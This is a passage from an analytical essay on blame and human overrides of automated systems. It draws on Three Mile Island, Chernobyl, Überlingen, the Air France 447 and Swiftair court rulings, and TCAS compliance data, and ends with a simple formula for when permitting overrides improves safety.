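Automation may also lead observers to blame the operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often blame the nearest human for the failure of an automated system over which that person had limited control. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision and protects the driver. Her main examples are Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic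 in 2009. Ice had blocked the plane's airspeed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in a situation they did not understand.

Elish's account describes the public reaction to Three Mile Island well, but it is less accurate about what the operators could control. Frederick had full control of the injection pumps and did what he intended, but he lacked correct information about the reactor. In an override disaster, the operator has by definition taken control away from the machine, so "limited control" is a weaker defense than it would be for someone only supervising. Elish's two cases show how blame can shift toward an operator, but not how often it does.

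In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine had killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made an error, people mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both had made errors, people blamed the machine less.

If this applies to real disasters, the verdict may depend on whether observers notice that the machine was also at fault. Someone who believes that the equipment at Three Mile Island worked properly and the operators interfered with it could blame them without being biased against humans. But even after learning about the misleading indicator light and the missing display, a biased observer may give these less weight than the operators' mistake.

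Courts may face this question more often as professionals use automated advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* reports a randomized trial in which laypeople and doctors imagined judging a malpractice case. In the case, a doctor had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a drug dose, and the patient had deteriorated. Participants rated whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision, which is a legal version of the substitution test. As the title indicates, following the advice could reduce the doctor's liability. This may be partly fair, because ignoring a generally reliable system is sometimes careless. But it also gives doctors a reason to follow advice they think is wrong.

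### What a bias can and cannot show

The same biases can distort verdicts against organizations. Managers at Babcock and Wilcox received Dunn's 1978 memo about emergency cooling among many other papers and did not know which accident was coming, but in hindsight the memo looks like an unmistakable warning. Woods and colleagues accept that investigators should ask how things looked to designers and managers, as well as to operators. In a parable that opens their book, enlightened people blame an accident on the organization and don't know what to answer when a small voice in the crowd reminds them that they have the benefit of hindsight.

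A tendency to blame operators does not show that any particular verdict is false, because a biased investigator can still be right. Woods and colleagues say that some actions are clearly erroneous. The first verdict on Chernobyl changed because investigators found that a supposed rule had not existed and that nobody in the control room had the crucial calculation, not because anyone showed that the earlier experts were prone to hindsight bias.

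The experiments are more useful for deciding which verdicts need checking. A claim that the danger "should have been obvious" deserves suspicion, because knowing the outcome is most likely to distort that kind of judgment. Hindsight is much less likely to distort a claim that the operators broke a specific rule they knew, or missed something that other crews had found in the same situation. The charge that the Three Mile Island crew took too long to find the leak is partly a claim of this kind, so it cannot be dismissed as hindsight.

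## Does the critique excuse too much?

The critique of operator-error verdicts excuses too much if it means that nobody is ever at fault, or that an earlier cause always matters more than what the operator did. A more modest version, which requires investigators to explain an action before they judge it, holds up against the main objections. But it doesn't settle who should be held responsible for an accident. Some of what the staff at Three Mile Island did before the accident is much harder to excuse than cutting back the pumps during it.

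### Does the argument clear everyone?

Designers, managers and regulators also act on what they know at the time. People in the Soviet nuclear industry widely believed that an RBMK would never reach the state in which its control rods were dangerous. A manager at Babcock and Wilcox could have read Kelly's memo about Davis-Besse as a complaint about one crew. If local rationality excuses Frederick for cutting the emergency cooling, it seems to excuse these people too, along with whoever hired and trained them.

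Dekker largely accepts this. He wants to explain accidents and prevent them, so he can let investigators trace causes as far back as they find useful without blaming anyone. His position is consistent, but it doesn't settle who is responsible, which courts and employers have to decide.

A better reply is that the same principle gives different results for people in different positions. Frederick had perhaps two and a half minutes and a gauge that seemed to show too much water. The managers who received Dunn's first memo had thirteen months and could have asked him what he meant. A competent person in Frederick's place might well have cut the pumps, but it is much harder to believe that competent managers with that much time could not have got a new instruction to the operators.

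Even if we accept this reply, there is not always someone to blame. Dunn and Kelly, for example, both thought the new rule was settled. An organization can fail badly even when nobody in it made a decision as clearly wrong as the result.

### What would count as operator error?

Investigators can find some weakness in design, training or management behind any accident. If finding one is enough to show that the operator's mistake was only a symptom, no accident could count against the new view, which makes it unfalsifiable. This objection applies most strongly to Dekker's claim that error does not exist as a separate category of behavior. It doesn't apply to his advice to begin an inquiry at the human error, which should be judged by whether it is useful.

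James Reason's work on latent failures had encouraged investigators to look further back for causes, but he came to worry that they were going too far. In *Are We Casting the Net Too Widely in Our Search for the Factors Contributing to Errors and Accidents?* (1999), he argued that remote factors such as commercial pressure are present in nearly every organization, including those without accidents. Because these factors cannot explain why one plant had an accident and another did not, they are better described as conditions than as causes.

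Reason's objection suggests a test. An earlier factor explains an error well if the error is common where the factor is present and rare where it is absent. The false indicator in the Halden simulator easily passes this test. The badly labeled panels at Three Mile Island may have been just as serious a fault, but nobody has made this comparison for them.

The same kind of comparison could support an operator-error verdict if the operators had accurate information, knew the rule, had time to act, and did worse than most crews in the same situation. The delay in finding the leak at Three Mile Island comes closest to meeting these conditions, since the crew had two hours to do something that most crews apparently managed. But it does not meet them all, because the crew's indicator light was misleading. The first cut in injection is much further from meeting them, because the Davis-Besse crew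 did nearly the same thing.

Erik Hollnagel and René Amalberti questioned in *The Emperor's New Clothes* (2001) whether "human error" is a usable concept. People use the term for the cause of an event, the action itself and its result, so a count of human errors can mix all three. Investigators can often avoid the term and be more informative by describing what happened, for example that Frederick reduced the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute while the reactor was losing more than that.

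But this argument supports using the term "error" carefully more than it supports dropping it. The B-17 pilots who retracted their wheels when they meant to move the flaps made errors by their own standards, not just by an investigator's. The two switches were identical, which explains the errors but doesn't mean the pilots made none.

The dispute is also confusing because the new view now covers several different ideas. Le Coze identifies three programs by different thinkers, which he calls methodological, formal and critical, and three versions of the new view in Dekker's work alone. Its offshoots include resilience engineering, which studies how organizations adapt to trouble, and Safety-II, which studies why work usually goes well. Le Coze finds that these ideas have appealed strongly to practitioners outside universities. That suggests people who do dangerous work recognize their own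 experience in the ideas, but they might also like a theory that blames them less.

### Was the accident inevitable?

Perrow's theory could excuse managers as well as operators, because it is hard to blame anyone for an accident that was bound to happen. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, argues that the Three Mile Island accident was not a normal accident and that management failures readily explain it. He focuses especially on how organizations communicate information. He observes that Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and that explaining the accident by management failures does this equally well.

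What happened to the warnings supports Hopkins. Dunn's rule would have kept the pumps running. Somebody only had to approve it, send it to the plants and train people to follow it.

Perrow can reply that his claim was not about this one sequence of events, and that a company that prevents one accident may still have another. That is fair, but it makes his theory harder to test. Hopkins's alternative has a similar weakness, because it applies to many kinds of disaster and an investigator could find fault with communication in most organizations. Hopkins's explanation is more convincing at Three Mile Island because the missing message was specific and somebody had already written it.

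In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues tried to test Perrow's theory against the records of whole industries. If he was right, the industries he classified as complex and tightly coupled should have more accidents than the others. Those he classified this way include nuclear weapons, which had never detonated accidentally in more than sixty years, and commercial aviation, with its very low accident rate. Perrow put manufacturing among the simpler, more loosely coupled industries, but it includes oil refineries and chemical plants, which have high accident rates. Mining ranks fairly low on his chart and has always been very dangerous.

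This evidence counts against Perrow less than it seems to. He was predicting only accidents in which several failures interact, and many deaths in mines and refineries may have simpler causes. He also said that normal accidents were infrequent. But with both qualifications, almost any safety record would fit his theory. Leveson and colleagues point out a similar problem with the political scientist Scott Sagan's collection of near misses involving nuclear weapons, which readers could take as evidence either that the world has been lucky or that the defenses are robust.

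They also quote a damaging footnote from Perrow's book, in which he admitted that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled some systems were from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. To the extent that he did, his chart cannot be evidence that complexity and coupling cause accidents.

They also argue, more constructively, that engineers can usually choose how complex and tightly coupled to make a system. Air traffic control is loosely coupled by design. It divides the sky into sectors, limits what passes between them, and keeps planes far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. On the night of the Überlingen collision, Skyguide had removed much of this margin by leaving Nielsen alone during the technical work.

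Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that adding backup equipment can make a system more complex and encourage people to take risks. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, officials trusted a second rubber seal to hold if the first failed, which helped persuade them to launch in cold weather, but the failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second. Engineers can also remove a hazard or make it much less likely, which usually costs less than adding protection against it. The RBMK's new control rods, for example, removed one source of danger without giving the operators another device to understand.

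Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst using her approach starts with what must never happen, such as the core running short of water, and asks whether everyone responsible for preventing it has the information and authority to do so. At Three Mile Island, the operators had the authority but lacked the information, and the NRC had useful information but did not pass it on. The approach explains a great deal without treating the accident as inevitable or requiring a culprit. It still needs a rule for where to stop, because an analyst could extend the inquiry to Congress and the voters.

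If Hopkins and Leveson are right, the organizations around the crew had practical ways to prevent the accident. That makes the operator-error verdict look worse, and it also removes the excuse that Perrow's theory might have given those organizations.

### What individuals still answer for

Just culture is an attempt to keep individual accountability without blaming whoever was nearest to the accident. David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, set out a widely used version for hospital managers in 2001. It separates three kinds of conduct:

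- In a slip or similar human error, people do something they did not mean to do. Managers should console them and look for a way to make the mistake less likely.
- In at-risk behavior, people take a shortcut because they no longer notice the danger or think it is justified. Managers should coach them and remove the reasons for taking it.
- In reckless behavior, people knowingly take a serious risk that they cannot justify. Managers may punish this even if nobody gets hurt.

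Basing the response on the choice rather than the harm directly addresses outcome bias. But these categories do not fit every override. Whoever left the two feedwater valves closed at Three Mile Island probably made a slip, and running the plant for months with a hot discharge pipe was a risky habit. Frederick's decision to cut the pumps fits neither category, because he acted deliberately, in line with his training, and thought he was protecting the plant. The remaining criticism of Chernobyl's operators is that they went ahead with a test nobody had reviewed in its new form, which fits at-risk behavior better.

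Two American doctors, Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, argued in *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009) that hospitals had taken the idea of no blame too far. They accepted that most errors come from competent people working in poor systems. But many doctors did not reliably clean their hands between patients, even though the task was easy and they knew they should do it. Wachter and Pronovost proposed penalties for persistent offenders, such as a week without the right to treat patients.

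They would allow such penalties only after a hospital had taught the rule, made it easy to follow and set up a fair way of checking. This order is sensible because it prevents managers from punishing people for problems the managers have not tried to fix. Punishment can also make people hide their mistakes, which keeps others from learning from them. That is less of a worry with hand washing, which colleagues can see, than with an error known only to the person who made it.

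### The falsified leak tests at Three Mile Island

Misleading gauges cannot explain what some of the plant's operators did in the months before the accident. Operators had to test the primary loop for leaks at least every 72 hours during steady operation, by comparing the water they added with the water they could account for. If more than one gallon a minute was escaping from an unidentified source, they had to shut the reactor down within 24 hours.

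Harold Hartman, one of the plant's licensed operators, told the NRC in May 1979 that staff had been falsifying these tests. They had trouble getting a result below the limit, so they sometimes added unrecorded water or hydrogen to the tank that supplies the loop during a test. The water made the loss look smaller, and hydrogen could also improve the result. Hayes (1984), in *Three Mile Island Nuclear Generating Station Unit 2*, reports that at least four operators, including Hartman, admitted to falsifying tests. None of the four was in the control room when the accident began. Operators also routinely threw away failed tests, and their supervisors knew.

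A federal grand jury indicted Metropolitan Edison in November 1983. The company pleaded guilty to one count and did not contest six others. According to ABA Journal's *Feb. 29, 1984*, it paid $45,000 in penalties and set up a $1 million fund for emergency planning in nearby towns. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation : TMI Cites 17 for Disaster* reported that the plant's owners eventually disciplined 17 employees. Their punishments ranged from a written reprimand to the loss of two weeks' pay, and the owners fired nobody.

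An NRC board then held 33 days of hearings on what individuals had done. The NRC accepted the board's findings in *Inquiry into Three Mile Island Unit 2 Leak Rate Data Falsification* (1988). The board found that virtually everyone in the operations department had misunderstood the rule and almost nobody trusted the computer's calculation of the leak. The staff had discarded at least half of the tests, and many operators had manipulated or falsified results. The board called it "remarkably unprofessional" that operators submitted results they did not believe and that foremen approved them.

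The NRC had required its approval before these employees could hold responsible jobs at the site's other reactor. It now lifted this restriction for all of them except James Floyd, the former supervisor of operations, whom a federal court had convicted of making false statements. Its two main reasons were that years had passed and that the irregularities had "directly flowed from management shortcomings in training and procedures".

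A regulator had therefore reached much the same conclusion as the new view, but about conduct that is harder to excuse than anything the crew did on the morning of the accident. The conclusion is reasonable for the discarded tests. The plant had not taught the rule properly or provided a calculation that people trusted, so by Wachter and Pronovost's conditions it would have been too early to punish anyone for throwing results away. But people do not need special training to know they should not falsify a safety record. Hartman acknowledged in a television interview that he had known it was a violation. He also said his superiors had told him to "get a good one", though the board found that operators did not expect to suffer for failing to get one.

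The substitution test works poorly here. Many of the operators' colleagues did the same thing, so on a simple reading the operators would pass. The test can show that a practice was common and that management was probably at fault, but not that the practice was acceptable. It works better for honest mistakes, where the question is how hard the right answer was to see. An operator who secretly adds water during a leak test already knows that an honest test might give a result he doesn't want.

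Falsified records also undermine the critique's own method. Dunn could warn about the Davis-Besse crew's mistake only because he had a truthful record of its actions. Investigators who want to find weaknesses before an accident depend on honest reports from the people who work with those weaknesses.

It is less clear whether the falsified tests contributed to the accident. Hartman said the plant had leaking safety valves, which may be why the discharge pipe was always hot. If the staff had reported honest results, they might have had to shut down the reactor to repair the leak. A hot pipe on March 28 would then have been a much clearer warning that the relief valve was open. Three Mile Island Alert maintains that the falsification kept the reactor running when it should have been shut down for repairs, and that the leak grew sharply just before the accident. ABA Journal reports that a lead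 engineer on the NRC's investigation believed Hartman's account of the valve problems and considered them "an important factor which affected the course of the accident".

But the one-gallon limit applied only to leaks from unidentified sources, and the staff already knew about the leaking valves, so it is uncertain how much of the excess came from those valves. A small leak is also different from a valve that sticks wide open. The falsification plausibly helped hide the leak from the crew, but it had little to do with the decision to cut the pumps.

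### How courts divide responsibility

In 2026, French courts convicted companies over two crashes in which the pilots had made serious mistakes. Neither crash was strictly an override disaster. On Air France Flight 447, one of Elish's two examples, the autopilot disconnected by itself. On Air Algérie Flight 5017, which crashed in Mali in 2014, an anti-icing system remained off when the crew needed it. But both courts had to decide how much responsibility an employer or manufacturer should bear for a crew's actions.

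French accident investigators found that the Flight 447 crew had mishandled the icing of the airspeed sensors and pushed the plane into a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Investigating judges dismissed the case against Air France and Airbus, which built the plane, in 2019. The Paris court of appeal sent it to trial in 2021, and a lower court acquitted both companies in April 2023 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the lower court found some "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash.

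On May 21, 2026, after a second trial, the appeal court found both companies guilty of involuntary manslaughter and fined each of them €225,000, the maximum. Its list of their faults, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), includes four by Airbus:

- The cockpit display did not give the crew a message explaining where the failure came from.
- Airbus had not introduced a new procedure for recovering from a stall. The court cited experts who thought the plane was still recoverable at 35,000 feet.
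- Airbus had classified the sensor failure as "major" and not "dangerous", which kept the European regulator from ordering corrective action.
- It had been slow to tell airlines what it knew about ice crystals blocking the sensors.

The court found that Air France had not trained its pilots properly for this failure and had underestimated the seriousness of similar incidents that its crews had reported in 2008 and 2009.

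The court concluded that each fault had contributed to the deaths indirectly but with certainty, and it rejected the defense that only the pilots' errors had caused the crash. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes it as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". That describes who should answer for the crash and cannot mean that the companies were its only cause. Most of the faults mattered because they kept the crew from reacting as they should have, so the court evidently accepted that the crew had reacted wrongly. Daniele Lamy, who leads the victims' association and lost her son in the crash, said the pilots had been "rehabilitated", according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). She is right about their share of the blame, but the ruling did not find that they had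 flown correctly.

The earlier incidents gave the companies a warning, as Davis-Besse gave one to Babcock and Wilcox. But the crews who reported those incidents had survived, so blocked sensors did not make a crash unavoidable. A proper substitution test would need to compare the weather, the time of day and what each crew saw on its instruments.

The conviction may not be final. Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, and a lawyer for the families thought another full trial was possible. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus objects that the ruling contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and what prosecutors argued at both stages. French judges have disagreed mainly about whether faults so far from the cockpit certainly helped cause the crash, which is a legal version of Reason's question about remote conditions.

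The connection was closer in the second case. On September 28, 2026, a Paris court convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter over Flight 5017, which it was operating for Air Algérie. The plane had stalled after ice affected it, and all 116 people on board died. Dominican Republic Post's *Paris court finds Swiftair guilty over 2014 Mali crash that killed 116* (2026) reports that the court convicted Swiftair because the airline had been negligent in training its crews for icy conditions, the captain had not completed an adequate proficiency check, and the crew had missed refresher flights they needed after a period of inactivity. The court held that this negligence had certainly contributed to the accident, according to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026).

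Swiftair also received the maximum fine of €225,000 and had ten days to appeal. It said it had followed safety regulations and that the trial should never have been held, because a Spanish court had already dismissed the case. The Paris court could cite checks and flights that these pilots had missed, whereas much of the case against Airbus concerned what it had told airlines in general. But nobody can be sure that a better-trained crew would have turned on the anti-icing system or recovered from the stall.

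These rulings are little evidence of how a court would treat a pilot who survived. Both crews were dead and only companies were on trial, so the judges did not have to choose a punishment for any crew member. The pilots of the private jet in Dekker's example survived and faced charges.

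## Do these disasters count against human judgment?

People who cite Three Mile Island or Überlingen against human judgment may mean that these operators reasoned badly, that people in general judge poorly when to override a machine, or that the system as a whole did worse with an override than it would have without one. The critique of operator-error verdicts rebuts much of the charge against these operators and weakens the claim about people in general, but it does not refute the claim about the system.

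Some criticism of the individuals is still justified. The operators at Three Mile Island were following their training when they cut the emergency cooling in response to a misleading gauge, and the crew at Davis-Besse had done nearly the same thing. But the Three Mile Island crew's conduct over the next two hours is harder to defend, as are the instructor's answer to his copilot over Überlingen and the decision at Chernobyl to run a test that nobody had reviewed in its new form.

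False indicators, poor training and contradictory rules explain much of what happened in these accidents, which weakens the case that people in general are bad at overriding machines. The accidents don't show that people are good at it, and evidence about how well people do it has to come from somewhere else.

The claim about the system, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether anyone reasoned badly. The pumps would have kept the core covered however sensible Frederick's reasons were for cutting them back. A reasonable override based on false information can still destroy the core. The critique makes this worry more serious, because if competent and careful people make the same mistake, hiring such people won't protect a plant. But this conclusion is about one morning at one plant. Whether operators should have an override at all depends on how overrides turn out over many occasions.

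### Why a collection of disasters is a biased sample

Override disasters are by definition cases in which the override did harm, so collecting more of them could never show otherwise. When a machine is wrong and somebody overrides it in time, there is often no accident to investigate. If nobody steps in, investigators are likely to classify the accident as an equipment failure or criticize the crew for trusting the automation too much. Perrow made a similar point that operators get no credit for breaking procedures when doing so works.

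Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, compare this to a problem that the statistician Abraham Wald worked on in the Second World War. The Allies wanted to add armor to their aircraft and plotted the bullet holes on the planes that came back. Wald realized that the armor should go where these planes had few holes, because planes hit there had not returned. Accident investigators have the opposite gap in their records because they study the planes that crashed and rarely the ones that got home.

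Holbrook and colleagues, writing for NASA as it planned for aircraft with less human involvement, object to an argument Uber had made about its proposed air taxis. Uber had argued that because pilot error is a leading cause of deaths, the safest course is to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible. Full autonomy may turn out to be safer, but this argument can't show it because it leaves out the accidents that pilots prevent.

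Flights often deviate from the plan. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, in which only 12.4 percent kept fully to the published arrival route, even with a tolerance of 300 feet in height and a mile to either side. Nearly all the others presumably landed safely. Pilots may have had good reasons to leave the route, such as avoiding a storm, so this isn't a count of broken rules.

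Unstable approaches come closer to rule-breaking. The plane nears the runway too fast, too high or otherwise out of position, and airlines generally expect the crew to break off and try again. In 2013 a working group from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the airline industry reported on how pilots use automation. Its *OUFPMS Report* draws on trained observers' records of 9,155 normal flights worldwide. On 97 percent of the unstable approaches the observers saw, the crew continued and landed safely. The few crews that broke off nearly always exceeded some limit in doing so, such as the maximum speed for the flaps.

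An investigator who studied only crashes would probably think landing from an unstable approach was reckless. But the safe landings are also weak evidence that the practice is sound. If it caused one accident in every 10,000 attempts, observers on a few thousand flights would probably never see one.

### Counting the times pilots coped

The observers noted a threatening aircraft malfunction on 20 percent of normal flights. The working group found that pilots regularly manage these malfunctions, usually with procedures and checklists. It also found that people rarely collect data on the good decisions that prevent trouble.

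Later writers have made the 20 percent figure sound more impressive. Holbrook and colleagues describe these malfunctions as "requiring flight crew intervention". A NASA presentation applies the figure to 244 million jet departures worldwide from 2007 to 2016, which gives about 48.8 million flights with an intervention. It compares these with 310 accidents caused by people, 80 percent of the 388 accidents in that period. *The Important Data You Dont See* (2024), an article from ALPA, an airline pilots' union, divides the number of flights by the number of accidents caused by people and concludes that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed.

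This comparison is unfair because it counts every malfunction that a crew dealt with, however minor, but only the errors that ended in an accident. The 80 percent is also the top of a range of estimates from other research. Above all, dealing with a malfunction doesn't necessarily avert an accident. Many malfunctions would have been harmless if nobody had done anything, and others needed only a checklist that a computer could perhaps have run.

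The figures are more useful as a break-even point. If one in 157,000 of these malfunctions would have ended in an accident without the pilots, pilots prevented as many accidents as their errors helped to cause. They probably do much better than break-even on today's planes. But manufacturers designed those planes to have pilots, and a plane designed to fly without them would handle many malfunctions itself. We can't tell from this comparison whether that plane would be safer.

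The accident reports provide a little more evidence that crews cope well. Investigators named a malfunction as a factor in 15 percent of the 26 accidents that the working group reviewed. If crews usually handled malfunctions badly, that proportion should be well above the 20 percent for normal flights. However, 15 percent of 26 is only four accidents, and the figure leaves out any malfunctions that investigators didn't think contributed to the accident.

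The working group also reviewed 20 major incidents that fell short of accidents, and more than half involved malfunctions. In one, on a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, in 2005, the automation acted on false information and the crew corrected it, almost the reverse of what happened at Three Mile Island. A software fault had let the autopilot and the main flight computer receive readings from an accelerometer that had already failed. The crew had no specific instructions for the upset that followed and had to rely on their own knowledge and skill.

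In another well-known rescue, US Airways Flight 1549 landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds disabled its engines. Investigators credited both the captain's decision to ditch and an automatic system that helps keep the plane from stalling. Such rescues are a biased sample too, since people remember them because they went well. *The Contribution of Pilots to Resilience in Normal Operations*, a later NASA study, treats "heroic saves" as a small part of what crews contribute. *The Contribution of Pilots to Resilience in Normal Operations. Part II* looks at everyday habits such as planning ahead in briefings.

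People can also be too slow to override machines. In about a quarter of the accidents that the FAA working group reviewed, pilots were overconfident in automated systems, and some were reluctant to intervene. The group had selected accidents that involved these systems, so the proportion doesn't apply to accidents in general. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that people tend to override machines too readily.

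### How often pilots follow collision warnings

The best figures on how people respond to automatic instructions concern TCAS, the collision avoidance system on both planes over Überlingen. The figures come from ordinary traffic, not from cases chosen because they ended badly. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) analyzed a year of radar recordings from busy European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They found 1,176 initial resolution advisories that lasted at least eight seconds.

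The results depend heavily on the scoring. The strict method compares a plane's rate of climb or descent eight seconds after the advisory with the rate TCAS required. FlightGlobal reports that, by this standard, pilots correctly followed only 38 percent of advisories and did the opposite of 33 percent.

Many of these pilots were only slow, and some may have done nothing wrong. The international standard gives a pilot five seconds to react and then expects a fairly gentle change, which by the eighth second can alter the plane's vertical speed by about 1,450 feet per minute. Planes that TCAS told to level off were typically climbing or descending at more than 2,100 feet per minute, so a pilot who did exactly what the standard expects could still be climbing after eight seconds. The strict method could count this as an opposite response. For advisories telling a climbing plane to level off,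 opposite responses fell from 42 percent after eight seconds to 14 percent after sixteen.

Michalski and Drozdowski also used a more lenient method, which compares what pilots did with what they could have done in the time. After eight seconds, it scored 55 percent of responses as correct, 31 percent as too weak, 9 percent as no response, 4 percent as excessive and 1 percent as opposite.

Pilots did worse with instructions to climb or descend, the kind that TCAS issued over Überlingen. Even by the lenient method, they correctly followed only 85 of 270. They responded too weakly to 104, not at all to 63, in the opposite direction to 9, and too strongly to 9. Flying opposite to a TCAS instruction, as the Tupolev's crew did, is therefore rare but not unique, while responding too weakly or ignoring the instruction is common.

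Pilots' own accounts are somewhat different. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* reports on a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, who said they had not followed 15 percent of advisories. The main reason, given in 45 percent of these cases, was that they had seen the other plane. A survey is likely to miss weak or late responses, because the pilots may have thought they were complying.

The radar figures can't show how often pilots judged badly, because Michalski and Drozdowski did not study why pilots failed to comply. A pilot who sees the other plane may be right that there is no danger, or may be looking at the wrong plane. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) also describes a high rate of nuisance alerts, especially near airports, where pilots often keep apart by sight. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) mainly blames the designers'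 assumption that every pilot would wait five seconds and then carry out the maneuver precisely, which real pilots often don't do.

Ignoring an advisory does seem to bring planes closer together. Michalski and Drozdowski looked separately at close encounters, in which the planes passed within a nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. In the seven where pilots correctly followed an instruction to climb or descend, the average vertical gap was about 460 feet. In the 26 where they did not respond, it was about 280 feet. In the two where they did the opposite, the gaps were 129 and 69 feet. The samples are very small, and nobody knows how close the planes would have come without TCAS.

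Even so, mid-air collisions are extremely rare. The *Safety Report Executive Summary and Safety Overview 2025* from IATA, the airlines' trade association, counts three between 2016 and 2025. Nearly all of the poor responses must therefore have been harmless, either because the pilots were right or because other safeguards and luck kept the planes apart.

### When does permission to override help?

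Permission to override a machine helps when the losses that people prevent by correcting it are greater than the losses they cause by interfering with it. As a formula, it helps if

p · d · A > (1 − p) · f · B

Here p is how often the automation is wrong, d is how often people catch it when it is wrong, and f is how often they override it when it is right. A is the loss that a justified override prevents, and B is the loss that a mistaken one causes. The formula leaves out cases where people let the machine carry on, because permission to override doesn't change the result then.

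Suppose, with invented numbers, that the automation is wrong 2 percent of the time, people catch 60 percent of its mistakes, and the two losses are equal. If people override it on 5 percent of the occasions when it is right, permission does harm, because 0.012 is less than 0.049. If a better display reduces this to 0.5 percent, permission helps, because 0.012 is more than 0.0049. For 10,000 occasions, the invented numbers work out as follows:

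| | Poor display | Better display |
|---|---|---|
| Automation is wrong | 200 | 200 |
| People catch the mistake | 120 | 120 |
| Automation is right | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| People override it anyway | 490 | 49 |
| Effect of allowing overrides | 370 more losses | 71 fewer losses |

Both columns could describe the same people. In the Halden simulator, a single indicator determined whether competent crews found a leaking valve within five minutes. That experiment wasn't about overriding a machine, but it makes it plausible that a display could have an effect this large.

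The example also shows how demanding the standard is. With these numbers, people have to be 49 times as likely to override the automation when it is wrong as when it is right for their overrides to do as much good as harm. People with the poor display do more harm than good even though they are 12 times as likely to override it when it is wrong.

The standard also rises as machines improve. If the automation were wrong only 0.2 percent of the time, even people with the better display would make about 50 mistaken overrides for every 12 useful ones. Their judgment would be no worse than before, but there would be fewer machine errors to catch. A system can therefore be safer without an override even if the people in it have good judgment.

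The size of the losses also matters. At Three Mile Island, cutting the pumps by mistake was much more dangerous than leaving them on too long. If a machine is right 98% of the time and a mistaken override does ten times the harm that a justified one prevents, people have to be 490 times as likely to override when the machine is wrong as when it is right for overrides to break even. Permission to override is easier to justify where the machine's mistakes do more harm than mistaken overrides.

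Nobody knows the real values for reactors or for TCAS. The radar data show how often pilots fail to comply, but without knowing when TCAS was wrong, we can't divide these cases into good and bad overrides. Averages can also hide large differences between situations. When a relief valve stuck open on a Babcock and Wilcox reactor, f may have been close to 1, since the crews at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island stopped or reduced injection. Operators may have been much more reliable in other emergencies. This favors restricting overrides only in situations where people tend to misuse them.

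### How well do the three cases fit the label?

| Accident | What would probably have happened if people had left the automatic system alone or obeyed it | Fit with "override disaster" |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | The core would have stayed covered | Close |
| Überlingen | The planes would have missed each other | Close by definition, but the crew was obeying a controller |
| Chernobyl | The reactor would still have exploded | Poor |

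Three Mile Island is the only one of the three in which operators caused the disaster by replacing a machine's correct response with their own judgment. It is good evidence that an override can make a system worse.

Over Überlingen, either instruction would have worked on its own, so the system did worse with two authorities than it would have with one. The collision counts much more against the people who left it unclear which instruction took priority than against pilots' ability to judge a collision risk for themselves, which the crews barely had a chance to use.

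Chernobyl hardly belongs in the group, because the shutdowns that the operators had blocked would have inserted the same dangerous rods. It does show how badly people can do when a machine gives them little information. The IAEA explains that at low power the detectors outside the core could not show how the power was distributed inside it. Operators had to rely mainly on experience and intuition, and they had little or no experience of a reactor in that condition. Some of their judgments were still poor, but it would be odd to cite the case as a reason to trust the automatic shutdown.

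### Remove the override, delay it or inform it better

If these operators were unusually bad, the remedy is to retrain or replace them. If people in general are poor judges of when to override, designers should remove the override. If the problem is how a particular system combines people and machines, designers can remove the override, delay it or give people better information, and the best choice depends on the system.

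Aviation has removed the choice by rule. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) states that pilots must follow these advisories immediately, even if they contradict air traffic control. This is the right remedy for Überlingen, where the crew had about half a minute and the other plane's safety depended on what they did. But the rule takes away only the permission to disobey, and the radar figures show that many pilots still didn't comply properly more than a decade after the international rules changed.

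Manufacturers can go further and have the autopilot carry out the maneuver. Airbus offers one function that helps crews follow advisories through the autopilot and another that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace. Reducing needless advisories may be as valuable, because pilots have less reason to ignore a system that is usually right. Automatic maneuvers are not better in every case. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that an automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced the share of the time that planes complied with advisories to climb through the other plane's altitude.

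Removing the override would be riskier in a reactor. Operators eventually have to stop the injection pumps, and the automatic system can fail to respond to a leak, as it did at Beznau. If people had no way to intervene, safety would depend on the reactor's designers having foreseen every accident.

A delay suits cases where the machine does little harm by continuing for a while. If operators at Three Mile Island had been unable to reduce injection for its first 15 minutes, Frederick could not have acted until after the sump alarm had sounded and the disc on the drain tank had burst. Most of the extra water would have gone out through the open valve. The crew might still have cut the pumps afterwards, since they discounted the alarm and the burst disc at the time. Dunn's 1978 proposal was a better delay, because it would have made operators wait until the pressure had recovered, however long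 that took.

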